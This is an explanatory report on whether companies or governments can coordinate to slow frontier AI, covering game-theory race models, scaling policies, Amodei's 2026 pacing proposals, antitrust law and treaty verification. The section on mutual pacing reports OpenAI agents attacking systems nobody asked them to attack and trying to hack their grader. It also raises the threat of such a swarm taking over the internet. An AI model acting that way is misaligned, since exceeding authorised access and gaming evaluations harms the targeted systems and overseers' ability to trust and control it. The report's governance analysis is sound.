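# Can coordination among AI companies or nations restrain dangerous AI development?

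## What coordinated restraint means, and why rivals might race anyway

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do this work. Many researchers and some of these companies' leaders think a more capable future model could pursue goals its makers never intended and escape their control, perhaps causing human extinction. Learning how to prevent this takes time, and competition between developers leaves less of it. So some people want developers or their governments to agree to slow or stop the riskiest work. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for such a slowdown, and the heads of several rival firms voiced support. The usual objection is that a developer that slows down will lose to one that doesn't.

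Coordinated restraint means that two or more developers or states limit AI development on the understanding that the others will too. They might agree on a pause, which halts some class of development for a fixed time or until a condition is met, or on pacing, which slows improvement in AI capabilities without stopping it. A party defects if it breaks the agreement, openly or secretly, to gain on those who keep it.

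A developer can also slow down alone. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes "burning a lead", where a company that is ahead uses its lead for safety work, from "dropping out of the race", where it slows down even though it will fall behind. But a six-month lead allows only six months of that work, and a company that drops out does not reduce the danger from the others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar result with an economic model of three competing laboratories. When one laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the safety it would get if all three were bound to that pace.

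### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) why people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered trying to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. She noticed that these people were willing to try to design a safe superhuman machine but thought it delusional to try to reach an agreement among people. She wanted them to be equally ambitious about both.

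Grace used "slowing down" to cover generally slower progress, a shift of effort from riskier research to other research, and a halt to particular categories of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, replied that these are quite different and that some would hardly count as slowing AI. The distinction matters for her evidence, because success in moving researchers towards safety work would not show that rivals can agree to a halt.

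Much of the essay answers the reasons people had given Grace for dropping the subject. Some thought the danger was too hard to explain for enough people ever to accept it. She answered that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys already put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10%, and that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders might bring a decent slowdown, though she admitted this was a guess without much evidence. Others thought regulators knew too little about AI to regulate it. She replied that regulators would need to understand AI to speed it up, but that ignorant rules slow things down all the time. To those who thought a delay of a couple of years was pointless, she said that safety research, public opinion and relations between governments can all change in that time. Some also feared that calling for caution would betray friends in the AI companies,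 but Grace doubted that those friends wanted to destroy the world either.

Grace also disputed the belief that societies cannot decline a valuable technology. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own research and then drew up guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium kills some 500,000 people a year. Her other examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives and geoengineering. Perhaps her strongest examples are human cloning and human genetic modification. Countries barely pursue either, even without an explicit agreement and although both might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who had edited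 the genes of human babies. Even when nobody objects to a technology, the economic incentive to develop it is not always strong. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace concluded from such cases that coordination can be looser than the treaty most people picture. The whole world avoids eating sand because nobody gains by eating it. People avoid other things because their neighbours would disapprove, or because many governments with similar interests pass similar laws. If a certain kind of AI is bad for whoever builds it, accurate information could largely replace an agreement.

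All of this depends on that "if", which Grace examined with three small games. In her arms race, weapons cost one unit and the side with more of them takes ten units from the other, so each side does better by building whatever the other does. In her "suicide race", any building destroys everything, so nobody has a reason to build. In the third game, which falls between these, building has a one-half chance of destroying everything. If the rival abstains, a player loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by abstaining. If the rival builds, the player loses 6 on average by building too and 10 by abstaining, so each player does best by matching the other. Grace said she had made the numbers up. She claimed only that nobody should assume the situation is an arms race, and she tentatively thought a near-term slowdown would be good.

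### Replies to Grace

The most damaging reader replies to Grace's essay concerned her examples. Few of the technologies on her list promised anything like the military or commercial advantage that governments and companies expect from AI. Nuclear energy, one of her cases, is mixed evidence, since societies held back power stations while states built up thousands of warheads. Refusing a new technology is also easier than giving up one an economy already depends on, as fossil fuels show. And eating sand has no upside, whereas a model slightly better than the last one usually brings profit and no catastrophe. Each developer therefore has reason to take every step short of the fatal one, and nobody knows which step that is. These replies badly weaken the inference from cloning to AI, but they don't refute Grace's smaller point that technologies are not inevitable and that people have refused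 lucrative ones.

A slowdown can also lead to a later jump in capability. Chips keep improving during a pause and researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so developers can advance several steps at once when it ends. Critics call this stored potential an overhang. In Gan's model, the stock of compute (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) doubles every six months whatever a laboratory does. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research then extends the dangerous period only from 18 months to about 22. But safety knowledge also builds up during those months, and under Gan's baseline assumptions delay still lowers the total risk. If safety researchers learned nothing while they waited, delay would only lengthen exposure to the models that already exist. Grace thought the argument for going fast now could go either way, and that still seems right, because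 no one has a good measure of how much safety research a year of waiting adds.

Another problem is that public pressure to slow down works best on companies that already employ safety teams and admit the danger. A company that sees no danger can call its product a tool and carry on. In a shorter version of her argument for TIME in 2023, Grace described the worry that a safer laboratory would pause and leave the future to a more reckless one. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, accepts that this is a real drawback. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stood still, a rival with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years. This is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but it applies to an agreed slowdown only to the extent that reckless developers stay outside the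 agreement or cheat.

Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, go further and hold that restraint does harm even when everyone observes it, because it delays cures, wealth and protection from other dangers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the risks of AI, made a related argument in 2026. As Carlsmith reports it, Bostrom counted only the interests of people now alive, many of whom will die before a safe superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks) could extend their lives. On that basis, even a perfectly run slowdown should last a few years at most, even if the initial risk from AI is 99%, because what matters is how fast the risk falls. Carlsmith puts the background death rate at about 0.75% a year and the yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe at 0.1%. For delay to be worthwhile, each year of it then has to cut the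 risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades, and he also gives weight to future generations, which favours waiting. The objection is therefore a good argument against an indefinite ban but a poor one against a pause of a year or two, unless one already thinks the danger is tiny.

### A worked game

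How the parties see the danger can change the game they are in. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual names for the four payoffs: the reward when both sides cooperate, the temptation for defecting against a cooperator, the sucker's payoff for cooperating against a defector, and the punishment when both defect. In a prisoner's dilemma, the temptation exceeds the reward and the punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff, so each side defects whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a stag hunt, the reward exceeds the temptation, so each side prefers to cooperate if the other does.

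In this invented example, two developers compete for a prize worth 100. The chance of disaster is 5% if both restrain themselves, 35% if one races and 40% if both race. If there is no disaster, a lone racer has a 90% chance of winning, and if both developers made the same choice, each has a 50% chance. If there is a disaster, each developer loses L. A lone racer has a 65% chance of avoiding disaster and then a 90% chance of winning the prize, so its expected payoff is 58.5 minus 35% of L.

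| What a developer does | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains, and so does the rival | 5% | 47.5 − 0.05L | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| Races alone | 35% | 58.5 − 0.35L | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Restrains alone | 35% | 6.5 − 0.35L | −0.5 | −28.5 |
| Races, and so does the rival | 40% | 30 − 0.40L | 22 | −10 |

At L = 20 this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by racing whether the rival holds back (51.5 against 46.5) or races (22 against −0.5). At L = 100 it is a stag hunt, because a developer who trusts the rival to hold back gets 42.5 by doing the same and only 23.5 by racing. The prize, the odds of winning and the chances of disaster are the same in both columns, and only L, how bad each side considers disaster, differs. The game becomes a stag hunt at L of about 37, and above 470 a developer would hold back even against a rival who races.

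In the stag hunt, whether a developer should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. It should hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 84% likely to do so when L = 50, 49% when L = 100, and 22% when L = 200.

Beliefs about the likelihood of disaster have the same effect as beliefs about its cost. If a developer with L = 100 thinks each chance of disaster is a fifth of the figure in the table, its payoffs, in the same order, are 48.5, 76.7, 2.3 and 38, which again make a prisoner's dilemma. One such sceptic is enough to make both sides race, because the sceptic will race whatever the other side does, and the worried side, foreseeing this, does better to race too. Carlsmith, who makes the general case for the stag hunt with a similar example, warns that false beliefs of this sort can be worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that sees no danger would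 not even want an agreement.

Rivalry can also bring back the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives losing the race a value of zero, but if each side counts defeat by the other as a loss of 50, the payoffs at L = 100 become 18.75, 20.25, −57.75 and −25. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people who reason this way misjudge their own interest, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, the gains from winning may be smaller than they look, and a country or company that races makes its rival more likely to race too.

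### What formal race models add

The best-known model of an AI race is more pessimistic. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams, each with a randomly drawn level of skill, that choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. Its probability of success equals its level of safety, and if it fails, it causes a disaster. All teams have the same level of "enmity", which measures how much a team would mind another team's success.

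In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger. In one case, complete neglect of safety can just make up for the widest possible gap in skill, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five if no team knows any team's skill, including its own. These figures rise to 67% and 83% if teams know either their own skill or everyone's, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. But when each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams lower the danger because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. And when teams don't much mind a rival winning and risk-taking greatly improves their chances, it can be safer for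 them to know everyone's skill than only their own.

Gan agrees that more laboratories make each one race harder, because each bears a smaller share of the danger its own speed creates. In his main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the estimated gap is only as reliable as those assumptions.

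However, a more recent model suggests the opposite about knowledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, while a threshold of safe capability rises at its own slower rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In what follows, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times no longer is. Between these limits either can happen, as in the stag hunt. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but a firm that slows down while its rival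 keeps racing gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. Faster safety research and more patient firms both widen the range in which pacing can last.

Below the lower limit, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they would have no use for an agreement. This is because, in the model, they lose only their future profits in a disaster. A hazard too low to slow two profit-seeking companies could therefore still be far too high for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

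Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest models for a time before release. In the middle range, where either outcome is possible, pacing now survives only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Secrecy therefore undermines restraint in this model, although it protected the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The two results are compatible because the models differ in whether rivals can respond to each other. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its precautions once and cannot answer a rival's choice, so it uses what it knows only to decide how much risk is worth taking. In the 2026 model, firms watch each other and can respond, which gives each a reason not to cheat. Openness is therefore most useful to parties that already have some mutual understanding to protect.

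People also seem to base their choices on what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game is weak evidence about companies or governments, but the result is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which the firm behind runs at full speed until it catches up and only the leader ever waits.

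## Agreements among AI companies

People who want AI companies to jointly restrain development have tried three approaches since 2023. They appealed to every laboratory to stop immediately, persuaded companies to promise to stop if a specified danger appeared, and in September 2026 began asking rival companies to slow down together.

### The 2023 appeal for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, during which laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.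 More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

No major laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had set that schedule itself, and he thought the letter lacked technical detail. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched a competing company, xAI, in July. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies continued developing it. Laboratories faced no penalty for ignoring the letter, and any that stopped would have had no way to tell whether the others had too.

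Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so safety researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His point about technical research is reasonable, but it doesn't address the request for shared protocols. Companies could have worked out common standards and ways to check one another without waiting for dangerous models, and they were still discussing both in the autumn of 2026.

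### Conditional commitments

Later in 2023, companies began to adopt responsible scaling policies, a kind of promise that requires little of them until danger appears. The developer names in advance a capability that would be dangerous, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the safeguards it would then need against misuse and theft of the model. It tests its models as it develops them. If a model has the capability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company cannot go further until the safeguards are in place.

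Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

These promises suit rivals who disagree about the danger. A company that thinks the threshold is far away gives up nothing by signing. If all the companies set the same threshold, none falls behind by stopping there. In practice, each company wrote its own thresholds, judged its own test results and kept the right to revise the policy.

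The policies changed what companies did. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). But competition led companies to weaken their promises to stop. In version 3 of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop alone, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. The policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe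 was significant, but it did not promise to pause if it was level with or behind rivals that kept going. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

So the two companies' promises had come to depend on their rivals' behaviour as well as on the danger. Players in a stag hunt likewise cooperate only if they expect the others to, but separate policies don't assure either company that the other will hold back.

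### Mutual pacing

Amodei tried to supply it on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for writing. The first was that AI had, he said, been advancing much faster since about the summer because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Little harm resulted, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

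He proposed that each company first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours. Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Other executives disagreed, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each laboratory already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but said a handful of companies must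 not control the process.

The endorsements led to fewer changes than the headlines suggested. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators and had begun working with some by November. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expects to raise capability significantly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman thought the older scaling policies had focused on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body earlier in the year, and Musk had suggested that competitors spend a week or two reviewing each other's new models. But according to Huamani, only Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to evaluators as of mid-September.

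OpenAI's quick response fits a theory that Amodei described in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He calls this a race to the top. It needs no agreement, but it works best for a leading company, and he admits that leading also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a bad trade-off, because rivals are drawn into the race to develop AI as well as the race to the top, and even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

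The November essay, published on the 30th, was more specific. Amodei outlined a US law based on five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test frontier models, and the government could block a release, or even internal use, if the risk was unacceptable.
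3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the next one.
5. The government would slow the frontier by blocking models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

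The fifth principle works like a responsible scaling policy, except that a company could not drop it when a rival pulled ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports letting the government block models but expects constant disputes over when it should, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would rather limit the compute companies can spend on AI research.

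Anthropic also took two steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said this period could grow. The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

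Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

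Lifland estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this figure slightly too low. The delay happens once, and Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. Amodei's "very substantial" and Lifland's estimate can both be right, because a company may lose customers over a six-week delay that barely changes when dangerous systems appear. But Amodei said the purpose of pacing was to gain a year or two, and by Lifland's estimates even the waiting period Amodei wants in law would provide only a few months.

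### What outsiders can check

Anyone can see whether a company has put a new model on sale. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. But companies, including Anthropic, had kept releasing models through the autumn, so there was no clear sign of a general slowdown, and it was too early to tell a pause from an ordinary gap between launches. A company can also keep training and using models it doesn't release. Its rivals then see less of its progress, and this kind of secrecy undermined pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

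The other promises are harder to check from outside. Parekh (2026) says in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic moved its pretraining run from November to January, but outsiders never saw the original schedule. They also can't see which model Anthropic's researchers are using, and Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and so start the 14-day wait. The public can learn from OpenAI's safety cases only if OpenAI publishes them.

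An embedded evaluator could check all of these from training schedules and records of how staff use each model. That is why Amodei calls evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to pace development. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic's evaluators are to have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

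Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He asked who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as its own engineers earn, they would not be independent, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thought Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, was a closer comparison. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution similarly said that companies control the arrangement themselves until they settle and publish their commitments.

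The right to publish is a safeguard because an evaluator who finds a broken promise can report it. But a company that can withdraw access can also remove an evaluator it finds troublesome, and only a law would prevent that. Amodei also wants such a law, so he and Karpf disagree mainly about how much a voluntary arrangement is worth until one passes.

### Antitrust law

Companies that want to go beyond separate promises and make an agreement face a problem under antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals normally compete on quality as well as price, so an agreement to improve products more slowly can harm customers much as an agreement to charge more can. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had agreed to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers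 settled without admitting it.

An agreement among companies to slow AI development may still violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A company that decides alone to slow down faces much less legal risk, even if it hopes its rivals will follow, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements.

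On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was by then called, alleging that the companies had already made an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs used no leaked documents and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. They argued that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work on safety. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and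 the decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent.

Amodei and Altman were partly talking about different things. OpenAI can write safety cases and give evaluators access without anyone's permission, and rivals probably have some room to develop safety tests together. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Altman's view is therefore sound for most of what OpenAI has announced. It is much less reliable for a shared limit on how fast models may improve, the part of Amodei's plan that could do most to stop a race. A US waiver would also not resolve the legal question abroad, and the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

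The US government showed some interest in an antitrust waiver but had not granted one. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reported that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill in July that would let AI companies share information about threats, which goes much less far than letting them agree on how fast to develop AI. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported another attempt to create an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

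Many critics shared that suspicion. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would agree on the standards and the pace of development. Huamani and Chan quoted his written response to Amodei's essay, in which he said that a small group of commercially aligned companies cannot write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Karpf accepted that Amodei was sincere but noticed that every proposal favoured Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and not worried enough to delay going public.

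The charge is strongest against a shared speed limit, which would tend to keep the companies in their current order. Amodei himself presented coordinated pacing as a way for developers to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The charge is weaker against Anthropic's delay of its own model, which gives rivals a chance to catch up, although investors did not seem alarmed and Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. A rule can suit the leading company and still reduce the danger. Gomez's objection is about who writes the rule, and a waiver that required a public authority to approve the terms would partly meet it. According to Constantin, Amodei wanted governments to permit the discussions but did not require them to take part.

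### Could a few leaders settle it among themselves?

In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asked what was so hard about an agreement. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that AI posed a huge and imminent risk, while apparently giving in to the pressure to race. She doubted that anything would stop the four of them if they talked and decided they wanted a mutual pause. They were rich, clever and very well connected, and she thought they could win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the deal. She acknowledged that they would need China's leader, but asked whether anyone had seriously tried to persuade him.

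Events that autumn partly supported this. The same four men publicly agreed on a direction within a day, and three of their companies were already talking despite their rivalry, contrary to what the usual picture of an arms race might suggest.

But Grace's argument assumes that the leaders want to pause, and they said they did not. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid. The measures Anthropic announced eleven weeks after the first essay were again its own and included no limit that its rivals had accepted.

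Four people were also too few to make coordination work, because Zuckerberg, who controls a company with the money to compete at the frontier, rejected it outright. If Meta kept racing, the others would have to fall behind or give up their restraint. The four also could not settle the legal question by themselves, because the plaintiffs accused their companies of making just such a private agreement.

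The companies also did not fully trust one another. In mid-September, Altman was "confident" that the industry could police AI safety, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026). Two months later, on the eve of Anthropic's stock market debut, he said he did not know whether Anthropic's AI development was safe, as Katz (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. He may have been trying to make a competitor look bad, but he also had no good way to find out, because there were no evaluators whom both companies trusted.

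## Checking that an international agreement is kept

Governments that agreed to limit AI would distrust each other as the companies do, and they would be better able to cheat than companies are, because a state can use its army and intelligence services to hide a project. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others comply. The history of arms control suggests that it works much better for some weapons than for others.

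### Germs, chemicals and uranium

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The programme was easy to hide because germs multiply from a tiny sample and a weapons plant looks much like a vaccine plant.

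The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, and chemical weapons are easier to see because an army needs tonnes of them, made from particular ingredients. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed that all of it was destroyed. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, kept using chemical weapons, according to the convention's own investigators. Members may also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site, which the host has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever demanded one.

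The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the easiest material to check, because a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, take large installations to make, and leave traces that inspectors can detect. But for years its inspectors focused on what states declared. Iraq worked on a bomb in the 1980s, partly at a site the inspectors visited regularly, and they discovered this only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared material. In 1992, its inspectors noticed that North Korea's plutonium figures were wrong, but the country later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb.

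An agreement on large training runs should be much easier to check than an agreement on research. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories make and which inspectors can count, much as they track uranium. But unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation, and the same chips can run a chatbot or train its successor. Research into better training methods is more like germ research, since a small team can do it in an ordinary office. Finished models are also like germs in that anyone who has one can copy it.

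### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that covers both. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. It would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to submit their code and data for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The 10^24 limit is well below what frontier models use. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, already took about 3 ×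 10^24 FLOP.

Under the draft, any cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Governments would have 120 days to register every larger cluster, with its location and any serial numbers, though according to an appendix, the search for the smallest of these is expected to take two years. Governments would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

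The research limits cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers train models outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which only to monitor. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

A council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee all this. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection, but the council can call for one only by consensus. As drafted, either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could block a complaint about its germ weapons. Both countries would also run their own intelligence efforts, which partly makes up for this. A refusal would be informative too, and *Verifying International Agreements on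 AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

### How long a secret training run would take

Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. It would need about 29,000 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen such chips would need about five years, so the 16-chip limit makes a banned run impractical for anyone who keeps to it. However, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could finish one in 29 days.

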